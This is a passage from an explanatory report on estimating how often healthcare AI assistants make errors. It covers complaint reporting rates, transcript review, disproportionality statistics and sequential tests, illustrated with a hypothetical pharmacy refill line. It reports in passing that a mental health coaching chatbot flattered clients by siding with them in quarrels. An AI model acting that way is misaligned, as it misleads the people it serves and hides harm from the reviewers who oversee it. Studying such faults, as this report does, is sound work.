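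A pilot at the University of California, Davis, provides a second comparison, from real appointments. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes, and the hospital asked each doctor to rate about 20 of their notes. They rated 356 in total and had a concern with 32% of them. Dividing the 0.93% by this figure again gives a ceiling of about 3%. Although the rating form took a median of 38 seconds, most of the doctors rated fewer notes than requested, despite reminders.

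However, the doctors thought that only 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) contained an error that could do serious harm if left uncorrected. If all the comments in Dai and colleagues' data had concerned such errors, doctors could have commented on as many as 17% of them. The 3% covers errors of every severity, so the share of dangerous errors that doctors commented on could be several times higher.

Errors by a refill line might also be reported more often than errors by a scribe. A doctor can fix a wrong dose in a draft note without reporting it, but a customer who notices that she has the wrong tablets has to contact the pharmacy to get the right ones.

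### Searching patient records

Olsen and colleagues, whose study Reiter summarised, searched more than 10.7 million psychiatric notes from a Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each. The region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, but the notes covered only the 53,974 people who had contact with its psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025.

The 38 cases came from 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and agreed on which patients' notes were compatible with harm from using a chatbot. The largest groups were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots in ways that might help, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

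Thirty-eight of 53,974 patients is about one in 1,400, but this isn't the rate of harm. Nobody routinely asked the patients about chatbots, and a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "the AI on her phone" would not have matched the search. The notes also don't prove that a chatbot caused the symptoms, since a patient who was already becoming delusional might have turned to one. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, called the cases "the tip of the iceberg". The number of matching notes rose over time, and he attributed part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

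A pharmacy could search its dispensing records for refills that a customer returned or that a pharmacist cancelled soon after the AI placed the order. The search would find errors that staff corrected without logging a complaint, but it would miss extra refills that customers kept.

### Watching conversations as they happen

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a supervised trial of Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, doctors stopped none of the 100 conversations. They were supposed to stop a conversation if someone was at risk of immediate harm, if the chatbot caused serious distress, if they saw potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked them to. Many of the researchers work for Google.

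The result is reassuring, but 100 conversations can't rule out a fairly common problem. If each conversation has a probability *p* of causing a stop, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this limit, which also applied to Doctronic's clean record, the rule of three. For AMIE it puts the upper limit at about 3%, which on the invented chain's 50,000 monthly calls would be 1,500 conversations that someone ought to have stopped. The researchers also switched to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations. Each version therefore has a clean record over only about 50 patients, and the limit for either one alone is about 6%.

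A supervising doctor spoke up three times, once to ask more about a patient's symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%.

The trial also left out many people who have trouble with a phone assistant. Patients needed English as their primary language and a device other than a mobile phone, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Five of the 114 patients who started could not finish because the system failed, and they aren't among the 100. On a refill line, though, a call that breaks down halfway is one of the failures the operator most needs to count.

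### Scoring every transcript

A doctor can't watch 50,000 calls a month, so some companies have AI models score the conversations. Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, does this for a chatbot that coaches clients between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes 352,649 conversations over ten months. Three of the five researchers work for the company, one advises it, and one collaborates with it on research.

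A separate model scores each conversation for safety, empathy and other qualities. Clinicians review safety alerts first. They also review a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of those the model didn't flag. They judged flagged conversations to be lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones.

Scult and colleagues don't report what share of the flagged and unflagged conversations were poor, so it is impossible to say how much the filter misses. Suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, and clinicians would rate 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the rest as poor. The flagged group would contain 100 poor conversations and the unflagged group 475. Clinicians who read only the flagged group would miss more than four-fifths of the poor conversations, which is why the random sample matters.

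The reviewers found that the coach was siding with clients in their quarrels with other people. Complaints would probably have missed this fault, because a client who has just heard that she is right has no reason to complain. The team traced part of the fault to how much of the earlier conversation the model received, and reduced that amount. Reviewers also found that the safety system was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services they didn't need.

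The largest numbers come from Hippocratic AI, whose voice agent phones patients and answers clinics' calls. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated raters score every call, and that the latest version made errors in 0.1% of calls, none of them harmful. The researchers work for the company, which has deployed the agent on more than 10 million calls. At that error rate, 10 million calls would include 10,000 with errors.

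The 0.1% and the scribe audit's 28% measure different things, so they don't show that a voice agent is hundreds of times safer than a scribe. Mukherjee and colleagues' own error rates vary greatly with what they count. They report 0.01% for medications and 7.3% for recognising medical speech. Both can be right, since an agent unsure of a word can ask the caller to repeat it.

When the agent mishears a drug name and doesn't ask for confirmation, the wrong name goes into the transcript. A rater that sees only the text will find the conversation polite and accurate and miss the error, so someone has to listen to the recording to catch it.

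### Correcting the invented chain's count

The correction itself is a single division:

estimated errors = complaints ÷ reporting share

If 5% of errors lead to a complaint, the chain's 12 complaints represent 240 errors. That rate is close to the median for drug reactions. A rate of 20% would match the more serious reactions in general practice, and 1% is about the most found for scribe comments under the relaxed standard. None of these rates comes from a pharmacy phone line, but together they give a plausible range.

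| Reporting share | Errors behind 12 complaints | Share of 50,000 calls | Errors that a month without complaints cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 1 in 833 | Up to about 15 |
| 5% | 240 | 1 in 208 | Up to about 60 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 1 in 42 | Up to about 300 |

The last column uses the rule of three again. A month without complaints is compatible with an expected number of complaints of up to about 3. If each error has a 5% chance of producing a complaint, that corresponds to up to about 60 errors (3 ÷ 0.05). The chance of 60 errors producing no complaints is 0.95^60, or just under 5%. A manager who receives no complaints in a month therefore can't conclude that the agent made no errors.

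The monthly number of complaints also varies by chance. A month with 12 complaints is compatible with a long-run average of about 6 to 21, so even if the chain knew that exactly 5% of errors led to complaints, its estimate would range from about 120 to 420 errors. In practice, uncertainty about that percentage matters more, because it gives the estimate a twentyfold range.

For some purposes, the chain doesn't need to know what share of errors lead to complaints. If the share stayed the same, the rise from 4 complaints to 12 suggests that errors tripled, whether from 80 to 240 or from 400 to 1,200. But the update may have changed the share too. If it made the agent tell callers that they were talking to an AI, and the share rose from 5% to 15%, the 12 complaints would represent 80 errors, the same number as the usual 4 did before. The chain needs to measure the share again after any change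 that could affect how people complain, and to allow for uncertainty in the share when it decides how many complaints should trigger a rollback.

An average reporting rate can hide a group that an AI agent serves badly. For example, a pharmacy chain might receive 5 complaints from callers who speak English as a first language and 5 from callers who don't. If the first group reports 10% of errors and the second reports 2%, the agent made 50 errors with the first group and 250 with the second.

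### Measuring the share

The most direct method is to check a random sample of calls. Reviewers listen to each recording, compare it with the prescription the agent ordered, and note any error, without knowing whether the caller complained. If they checked 2,000 of the chain's 50,000 calls and found 10 errors, the month's total would be about 250 errors, and 12 complaints would imply a reporting share of 4.8%. Allowing for sampling error, the total could be anywhere from 120 to 460 and the share from about 3% to 10%, which is still a wide range but much narrower than 1% to 20%.

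At three minutes a call, the review would take 100 hours. The chain could cut this by leaving out callers who only wanted the opening hours, or by having AI models do a first pass. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 running models to check their 565 notes. At the same price per item, checking 2,000 calls would cost roughly $1,900. The chain would need agreements with the model providers before sending them patients' conversations, and people would still have to listen to some recordings.

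The reviewers need a written definition of an error that stays the same from month to month. If they count awkward pauses one month and only wrong orders the next, the reporting share will appear to jump. The complaints must also match the definition, so a complaint about a bag that went to the wrong customer shouldn't count if the reviewers couldn't have found that error in the call. The chain should also wait before calculating the share, to allow for late complaints about ninety-day refills.

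Calling patients back catches errors that no recording can show, such as a refill that the agent ordered correctly but the store never filled. A pharmacist could call a random sample of patients a week after their refill was due, ask them to read out the label, and check it against the prescription. The pharmacist could then ask those with a problem whether they had already noticed it, knew that an AI had taken the order, or had told anyone. Their answers would show where reports get lost. If most had noticed but told nobody, the chain needs an easier way to complain, but a better complaints form won't help much if most had not noticed.

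The pharmacist should count only complaints that customers made before the callback, because the call will prompt some people to complain. People who don't pick up are a bigger problem, particularly if they are also those who struggle with the phone agent. Staff could ask a sample of customers the same questions at the counter, and a carer might answer for someone who finds phone calls hard. The caller should be a person, because a customer who couldn't make herself understood by the AI will struggle with an AI survey too.

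A third method is to plant errors, using invented prescriptions and volunteers instead of patients. The agent might read back the wrong strength, and the chain would count how many volunteers noticed and how many of those reported it. No real order should leave the pharmacy as part of the test. Volunteers who know they are in a test will probably pay closer attention than customers do, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on how often customers notice and report errors.

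Planted errors work better for testing the chain's own staff. A manager could slip 20 recordings with known errors into the reviewers' pile. If the reviewers found 16, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real errors too, so the 10 they found in the sample of 2,000 should be adjusted to 12 or 13. The estimated total would rise from 250 to about 310, and the reporting share would fall to just under 4%. The manager could also send invented complaints through the ordinary channels, such as a long voicemail about parking that mentions the wrong tablets only at the end, and see whether anyone files them as a safety matter.

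## Finding a signal without knowing the number of users: disproportionality analysis

A pharmacy chain can count the calls its own assistant takes, but a regulator or researcher comparing several vendors' assistants usually cannot. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that for most kinds of AI harm, usage figures do not exist or are not public. Similarly, drug regulators may know how many people reported liver damage after taking a drug, but not how many took it.

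Disproportionality analysis doesn't require the number of users because it compares reports with other reports. An analyst calculates what share of the reports about one product describe a given kind of event, then compares it with the share for other products. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1970s and its routine use to the late 1990s. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, held almost 40 million reports at the end of 2024, too many for anyone to read, so analysts use the method to decide which ones to read first.

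### The table of reports

The invented chain received 12 complaints about drug, dose or refill errors in the month after its update. Suppose it also received 88 other complaints about the assistant, and that a shared database holds 500 complaints about other vendors' refill assistants, 20 of them about the same kinds of error.

| | Drug, dose or refill errors | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
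| Updated assistant | 12 (*a*) | 88 (*b*) | 100 |
| Comparison systems | 20 (*c*) | 480 (*d*) | 500 |

Errors make up 12% of the complaints about the updated assistant and 4% of those about the others. The number of calls isn't needed because it affects both columns equally. Suppose an assistant takes *N* calls, with *e* errors and *o* other annoyances per call, and customers report a fraction *s* of the errors and a fraction *t* of the annoyances. Then

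error complaints ÷ other complaints = (*N* × *e* × *s*) ÷ (*N* × *o* × *t*) = (*e* × *s*) ÷ (*o* × *t*)

An assistant with ten times as many callers gets ten times as many complaints of both kinds, so the result doesn't change. It also stays the same when a chain makes complaining easier, provided that *s* and *t* rise by the same factor. But the result goes up if *e* or *s* rises, or if *o* or *t* falls, and only a rise in *e* means that the assistant is making more errors.

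### The ratios and the screening rule

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)] = 0.12 ÷ 0.04 = 3.0

The usual screening rule comes from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, who developed it on Britain's Yellow Card reports. A product and an event pass the screen if there are at least 3 reports, the PRR is at least 2, and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if errors made up the same share of complaints in both rows. By chance alone, it would reach 4 a little less than one time in twenty. Analysts often use a version with Yates's correction, which makes the test more cautious when counts are small:

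χ² = *n* × (|*ad* − *bc*| − *n*/2)² ÷ [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Here *n* is the total number of complaints, 600, and chi-squared is about 9.0, so the updated assistant passes all three parts of the screen. This result depends on careful counting. If 5 of the 12 complaints were duplicates, the PRR would fall to 1.8 and the assistant would no longer pass.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares errors with other complaints instead of with all complaints:

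ROR = (*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*) = (12 ÷ 88) ÷ (20 ÷ 480) = 3.27

Its 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the figure:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

For the chain, the interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest count, the 12 error complaints, so collecting thousands more complaints about other vendors would narrow the interval only slightly. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, a study of a dangerous reaction to psychiatric medicines, counts an ROR as a signal if the lower end of its interval is above 1 and applies the Evans rule to the PRR.

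The European Medicines Agency calls a result that passes such a screen a "signal of disproportionate reporting". *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review, recommends using that term and never calling the result a risk, because it describes what people reported rather than what happened to patients.

### Why small counts need shrinking

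A ratio based on only one or two reports can be very large. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. About 0.03 reports would have been expected by chance, so the observed count was about 33 times the expected count.

Bayesian methods reduce this problem by starting from the assumption that the product and the event are unrelated, then letting the reports move the estimate away from it. The WHO's measure, the information component (IC), does this by adding one half to both counts:

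IC = log₂[(observed + ½) ÷ (expected + ½)]

The expected count is the number of reports about the product multiplied by the share of all reports that describe the event. An IC of 0 means that people reported the event as often as expected, and each additional point means that the ratio inside the brackets doubles. For the single autism report, this ratio falls from 33 to about 2.8, and the IC's credibility interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) extends well below 0. With 100 reports and 3 expected, the same ratio of 33 would fall only to 29. Statisticians call this pull towards "no association" shrinkage, and it weakens as reports accumulate.

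For the invented chain, the expected count is 100 × 32 ÷ 600, or 5.33, and the IC is log₂(12.5 ÷ 5.83), or about 1.1, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.8. Analysts generally count an IC as a signal if the lower end of the interval is above 0, so the assistant's IC narrowly qualifies as a signal.

An IC of 1.1 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.1. This is lower than the PRR of 3.0, mostly because the expected count includes the updated assistant's own complaints. In VigiBase this hardly matters, since almost any drug accounts for a tiny part of the 40 million reports. In a small pool of AI vendors, complaints about one large vendor could raise the expected count enough to hide that vendor's errors, so the PRR or ROR might be a better choice.

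Another Bayesian method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the whole table of products and events to determine how strongly to shrink the estimates. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) describe this and many later methods in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, and list free software for most of them. They would also like analysts to report the size of an association with its uncertainty instead of just "signal" or "no signal". An estimate of 1.5 with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 is much less certain than one with an interval from 1.45 to 1.65, although the same screen would flag both.

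Shrinkage does not solve the problem of running many tests. If a database covered 30 assistants and 20 types of event, there would be 600 pairs to check. With a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for each, about 15 pairs would be flagged even if no assistant were worse than the rest. Tan and colleagues describe likelihood ratio tests that control false alarms across the table. A chain that tests only one type of event, chosen in advance, needs them much less.

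### What a news story does to the ratio

Suppose a newspaper mocks the updated assistant's voice, and 100 more customers complain about the voice. The assistant makes exactly as many errors as before, and the same 12 customers complain about them.

| Measure | Needed to pass | Before the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Chi-squared | At least 4 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
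| ROR (95% interval) | Lower end above 1 | 3.27 (1.5 to 6.9) | 1.53 (0.7 to 3.2) |
| IC (95% interval) | Lower end above 0 | 1.1 (0.2 to 1.8) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.1) |

The signal disappears on every measure because errors now make up 12 of 200 complaints instead of 12 of 100. A vendor could therefore look safer if it irritated its customers in other ways and they complained about that.

A story about wrong doses would have the opposite effect. If it led 15 more customers to report errors they would otherwise not have reported, the PRR would rise from 3.0 to 5.9, again with no change in the assistant. Publicity has inflated drug safety reports in this way. In 1999, after a fraudulent and since retracted paper had linked the MMR vaccine to autism, VigiBase received 42 reports of autism after MMR, against 0.4 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues say that the publicity also increased reports of autism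 after other vaccines. News about one pharmacy's assistant could likewise lead other vendors' customers to report errors they had previously ignored, which would raise the comparison group's share and make the first assistant look better.

An analyst can plot the ratio by week and check whether it changed when the story appeared. The analyst can also calculate it using only the complaints that arrived before the story, which the publicity can't have affected, though this leaves fewer complaints to work with. Neither check proves that the later reports are false, because some of the customers who wrote in after the Kinney story might have had the wrong tablets for weeks without knowing whom to tell.

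The flood of voice complaints is an example of masking, in which many reports of one kind hide a signal of another. Masking can also come from the comparison group. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, and account for 43% of the reports of it in VigiBase. These reports made rhabdomyolysis look like a common complaint about drugs in general, so its association with the antidepressant venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010, 17 years after the drug was approved in the United States. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports of rhabdomyolysis with statins, the association appeared in the data for 2003.

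The chain can do the same with complaints about voices, but it has to remove them from both rows. Suppose 10 of the updated assistant's original 88 other complaints were about its voice, as were 60 of the comparison systems' 480. Without these, errors would make up 12 of 90 complaints about the updated assistant and 20 of 440 about the others, for a PRR of 2.9. If the chain removed voice complaints only from the updated assistant's row, the PRR would be 3.3, which exaggerates the difference.

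Masking by other vendors would be harder to undo. If several assistants used the same speech-recognition model and it began to confuse two drug names, error complaints would rise in both rows of the table. With 60 error complaints about the comparison systems instead of 20, the PRR would fall to 1.1 and the updated assistant would look normal. A count of error complaints over time would be more likely to reveal the problem.

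### How well the method has found known drug harms

Researchers test the method on drugs whose effects are already known. In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used 165 drug-event pairs in which the drug causes the event and 234 in which it does not. The events were heart attacks, bleeding in the upper digestive tract, and sudden kidney or liver injury. The researchers searched VigiBase, which then held more than 21 million reports.

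In the basic analysis, which counted only drugs that the reporter suspected, the ROR detected 64% of the true harms and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the false ones. The IC performed almost the same, at 64% and 6.8%. Both measures missed more than a third of the true harms, even though the database covered half a century of reports.

Even with a false-positive rate of 7.3%, most of the pairs a screen flags can be false, because most pairs of products and events in a real database are harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs were real harms. At the ROR's rates, the screen would flag 13 of them and 72 harmless pairs, so only about 15% of the flagged pairs would be real harms. That may be acceptable if the next step is to spend an afternoon reading complaints, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to switch off an assistant.

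Khouri and colleagues repeated the analysis in six other ways, such as using only American reports or only serious cases. Nearly 60% of the pairs could give a positive result in one analysis and a negative result in another. A vendor could therefore run several analyses and publish only the most reassuring one. To prevent this kind of selective reporting, Khouri and colleagues want researchers to register their plans beforehand. Comparing the analyses can also help separate true harms from false ones. True harms gave a positive result in a median of five of the seven analyses, and false ones in none, so a positive result that holds across most reasonable analyses deserves more attention.

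The finding most relevant to AI is that the ROR missed 60% of the true harms when the analysis covered only the first five years after each drug's approval. The main problem seems to have been a shortage of reports, since about half of all the pairs had too few to calculate an ROR. A refill assistant might have a new version every month, so it would always be in the period when the method works worst.

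Even these figures may overstate how well the method gives early warning. Once a warning about liver damage appears on a drug's label, doctors look for the damage and report it more often, which makes it easier to detect in old data. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, point out that most tests can't separate reports made before a harm was confirmed from those made after, because their lists of known harms have no dates, so they built a dated list for drugs authorised across the EU.

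Results on other data have been weaker. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* tested the IC and the gamma-Poisson method on reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2009. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of true and false harms, was between 0.60 and 0.67.

Evans and colleagues tested their screen on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain and investigated the drug-reaction pairs that passed. Between 1996 and 1998, 481 pairs passed. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further evaluation. The large share of known reactions suggests that the screen detects real effects. It also left about 80 possible new hazards to investigate, a manageable number for a regulator. But the results may not hold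 for drugs with fewer reports, and the figures do not measure how many hazards the screen missed.

According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, a European research project called PROTECT concluded that analysts can choose whichever disproportionality measure is easiest to use and interpret. For a pharmacy chain, that favours the PRR, which a manager can check on a calculator. The threshold should depend on how early analysts want a warning and how many false alarms they can investigate.

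### Risk and cause

The PRR depends on the mix of complaints, so a PRR of 3.0 doesn't mean that the updated assistant makes three times as many errors per call as its competitors. Suppose the vendor shortens the menus and replaces the hold music, and other complaints fall from 88 to 28. Errors would then make up 12 of 40 complaints, and the PRR would rise to 7.5, even though the assistant had improved and was no more dangerous. But if the assistant became three times as bad at everything, it might receive 36 error complaints and 264 others, and the PRR would stay at 3.0.

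*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes several comparisons of these ratios with the risks measured in clinical studies and finds only moderate to weak correlations. The review accepts ratios as a way to prioritise possible harms when no better data exist. It advises against using them to rank drugs by safety, and the same objection applies to ranking AI vendors. An operator with a large ratio should then estimate the error rate from a sample of calls.

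The method also works poorly for events that are common anyway. The painkiller rofecoxib increased the risk of heart attacks, but many of its users were at risk of one even without the drug. According to the same review, a search of medical records and insurance claims could have identified the problem about four years before spontaneous reports did. Wrong and late refills are also common without an AI assistant, so the method is better suited to failures that people seldom make, such as reading one customer's prescriptions to another.

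A high ratio also doesn't prove that the product caused the events. In VigiBase, Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of stroke with insulin, when 114 were expected. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 strokes when 166 were expected, so the apparent association reversed.

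A pharmacy chain could make the same mistake if it introduced the assistant first in stores with many elderly patients who take ten medicines each. Those patients have more prescriptions that could be mixed up, whether a person or the assistant answers the phone. Comparing complaints from patients with a similar number of prescriptions would reduce the problem. The chain should also read the complaints and listen to the calls to check whether the assistant ordered the wrong tablets, since a ratio can't show this.

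Dividing reports into groups can reveal a harm as well as explain away an apparent one. VigiBase has fewer reports of hepatitis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone than expected, 297 against 350. Among patients over 85, however, it has 31 reports against 13 expected, and hepatitis now appears on the drug's label. Complaints about an assistant that serves most callers well but mishears people with impaired speech could show the same pattern. But smaller groups have fewer complaints, and an operator that tries enough groups will find a high ratio in one by chance.

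### Which comparison is fair

The chain could compare the updated assistant with its previous version. Both served the same stores, and the same staff took the complaints, so reporting habits should differ little. Suppose the old version received 4 complaints about errors and 46 others in a usual month. Errors made up 8% of its complaints, and the PRR for the update is only 1.5 because other complaints have nearly doubled. Yet error complaints have tripled on the same 50,000 calls. Since the chain knows how many calls the assistant handled, it should compare complaints per call and use the PRR only as a check. If error complaints had risen no faster than others, a new, easier complaints form might explain both increases.

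Comparing against the old version can miss a fault that both versions share, because the ratio will then be close to 1. A news story can also distort the ratio if it falls in one version's month and not the other's. The chain could reduce the second problem by updating half its stores first and comparing the two halves over the same weeks.

A comparison with other vendors can expose a fault present from the beginning, but only if their assistants do similar work. An AI receptionist that only books appointments can't order the wrong strength of a drug. If the database consisted mostly of complaints about receptionists, every refill assistant would appear to have too many medication errors.

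Drug researchers disagree about how far to restrict the comparison. When Khouri and colleagues compared each drug only with others in its therapeutic area, the ROR missed 52% of true harms instead of 36% and flagged 17% of false ones instead of 7%. One reason may be that similar drugs often share side effects, so a cancer drug that damages the heart can look unremarkable among others that do the same. The Italian and Swedish reviewers therefore recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

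For AI assistants, the narrower comparison will probably need to come first, because their jobs differ so much. *Safety Profiles Related to Dosing Errors of Rapid-Acting Insulin Analogs* is a useful model, partly because it concerns errors in how people use a medicine and not just reactions to it. It compares reports of dosing errors for rapid-acting insulins with those for longer-acting, premixed and human insulins, and for insulins as a whole. A refill assistant could similarly be compared with other refill assistants, then with all pharmacy phone systems, then with the whole database.

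Comparing the assistant with the pharmacists and receptionists who would otherwise answer the phone is most relevant to an operator's decision, but complaints are least reliable for this comparison. If a pharmacist says "10 mg" by mistake, the customer can object at once, and the pharmacist will correct the order without anyone recording a complaint. The same customer might hang up on the assistant and write to head office. Customers may also hesitate to get a pharmacist they know into trouble. Human service attracts its own complaints about rudeness and waiting, which lower the share of complaints that concern errors. An operator would learn more by having reviewers check a sample of calls to each service under the same rules.

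### What AI assistants would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of an AI product. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) presents the closest method based on individual reports, which tests them as they arrive. Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate trends in harm and in use separately, and do not classify a risk when the evidence is too weak. They also say there is no agreed method for analysing AI incidents or comparing them over time. One obstacle is that official records are thin, since MAUDE leaves out most AI refill lines and receptionists.

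Vendors and operators would first have to agree on a list of event types. Drug databases code reactions with a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, but two people can still choose different terms for the same event. Without a shared list, one pharmacy might record "wrong dose" where another records "customer confused about strength". If half of the invented chain's 12 error complaints were filed under a label the analyst didn't search for, the PRR would fall to 1.5. A workable list would separate a wrong drug from a wrong strength, an unwanted refill from a missed one, and an error that staff caught from one that reached the patient.

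Each record should also cover one patient's experience. A ratio based on entries in the AI Incident Database would be meaningless because one entry can represent many conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched that database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, but estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

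Every complaint record would need to identify the version of the software that handled the call, including any underlying model from another company. The version would serve the same purpose as a drug's name in VigiBase. If the invented chain combined the updated assistant's complaints with those from five typical months of the old version, errors would make up 32 of 350 complaints, and the PRR would fall from 3.0 to 2.3. The fault would look milder because most of the complaints would be about the old version, which didn't have it.

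Finally, someone would have to pool complaints from many vendors, preferably a regulator or an independent safety organisation, because vendors have little reason to give their complaints to a competitor. That organisation would need the customers' own words as well as the codes, because a reviewer has to read the complaints behind a high ratio. It would also need a way to match duplicates without exposing patients' names.

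Each version would need a fair number of complaints, though the pool could be smaller than VigiBase. With the comparison group used here, an assistant with 25 complaints, 3 of them about errors, would have the same PRR of 3.0 but a chi-squared of only 2.0, so it would not pass. With 50 complaints, 6 of them about errors, chi-squared would be 4.8 and the assistant would pass. A single doctors' practice might take years to collect 50 complaints about its AI receptionist, while a vendor with hundreds of practices could have them in weeks if the practices passed them on. A small vendor that updates its software every month might never reach 50 for any one version. It could combine versions whose changes did not affect how the assistant identifies drugs and doses, as long as it decided which ones to combine before looking at the complaints.

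## Testing reports as they arrive

After a pharmacy chain updates its refill assistant, a manager will probably look at the complaints every week. With an ordinary statistical test, each look adds another chance of a false alarm, in which the test crosses its threshold even though the rate of harm has not risen. An operator can check a sequential test after every new report without increasing the rate of false alarms.

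### Why weekly checks produce false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the manager runs it once. If she tested each week's complaints separately for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Testing the running total each week lowers that chance, because each total includes all the earlier weeks and the results tend to agree. But the chance still rises with each test, as *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) showed for trials of two equally good treatments.

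| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A manager who checks every week for a year runs about 50 tests, so she has roughly a one-in-three chance of wrongly blaming an update. If she never stops checking, she is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

Pocock's solution was to make each test stricter. Someone who plans ten tests should act only on a result significant at about the 1% level. In a lymphoma trial with five analyses, the final difference between two drug combinations was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the 1.58% level that five tests require, and Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive". A pharmacy using this method has to decide the number of tests in advance, when it may not know how long the assistant will stay in use.

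### Comparing complaints with the usual number

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pioneered weekly checks of new vaccines, using a method called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain how it works. The test compares two explanations of the count so far: that the rate is unchanged, or that it has risen by whatever factor fits the count best. If *c* is the number of events since the start and *μ* is the number expected, the evidence for a rise is

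LLR = (*μ* − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c* ÷ *μ*)

whenever *c* is larger than *μ*. The analyst compares this figure, the log-likelihood ratio, with a threshold that already allows for continuous checking up to a chosen limit.

Suppose the invented chain decides to monitor the update until it would normally have received 20 complaints, which takes five months at 4 a month, and to ignore any alarm before the third complaint. Kulldorff and Silva's threshold is then 3.29. After one month, with 12 complaints, the LLR is (4 − 12) + 12 × ln 3, or 5.2. If the complaints arrived evenly, the test would have signalled at the eighth one, around day 20.

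Without a minimum number of complaints, a single complaint could set off the alarm if it arrived within about two hours of the update. Requiring a few complaints also makes the test better at finding real problems, since the threshold for later complaints can be lower. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six.

With these settings, the test would almost certainly detect a tripling of complaints. It would detect a doubling 94% of the time, after seven weeks on average, but would miss a 50% increase about half the time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) says that reports on AI models that grade clinical AI should state which changes the monitoring can detect and how quickly. A pharmacy should know the same about its complaints test, or it may assume that nothing has changed whenever the test raises no alarm.

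MaxSPRT also assumes that the expected number is right. If the chain's true average were 6 complaints a month instead of 4, the LLR after 12 complaints would be only 2.3, and there would be no signal. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured the effect of a poor comparison. They compared the rates of 93 outcomes after swine flu vaccination with rates from the previous year. The vaccine could not plausibly cause any of these outcomes, which included a bruised toe, so any signal was a false alarm.

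Monthly testing with no correction gave false alarms for 28.0% of the outcomes. MaxSPRT reduced this only to 18.3%, because the two groups of patients differed in ways unrelated to the vaccine. When the researchers also used the harmless outcomes to estimate and correct for that bias, the rate fell to 5.4%. In a second design, which compared each patient with themselves at other times, the rate was 4.3% without correction.

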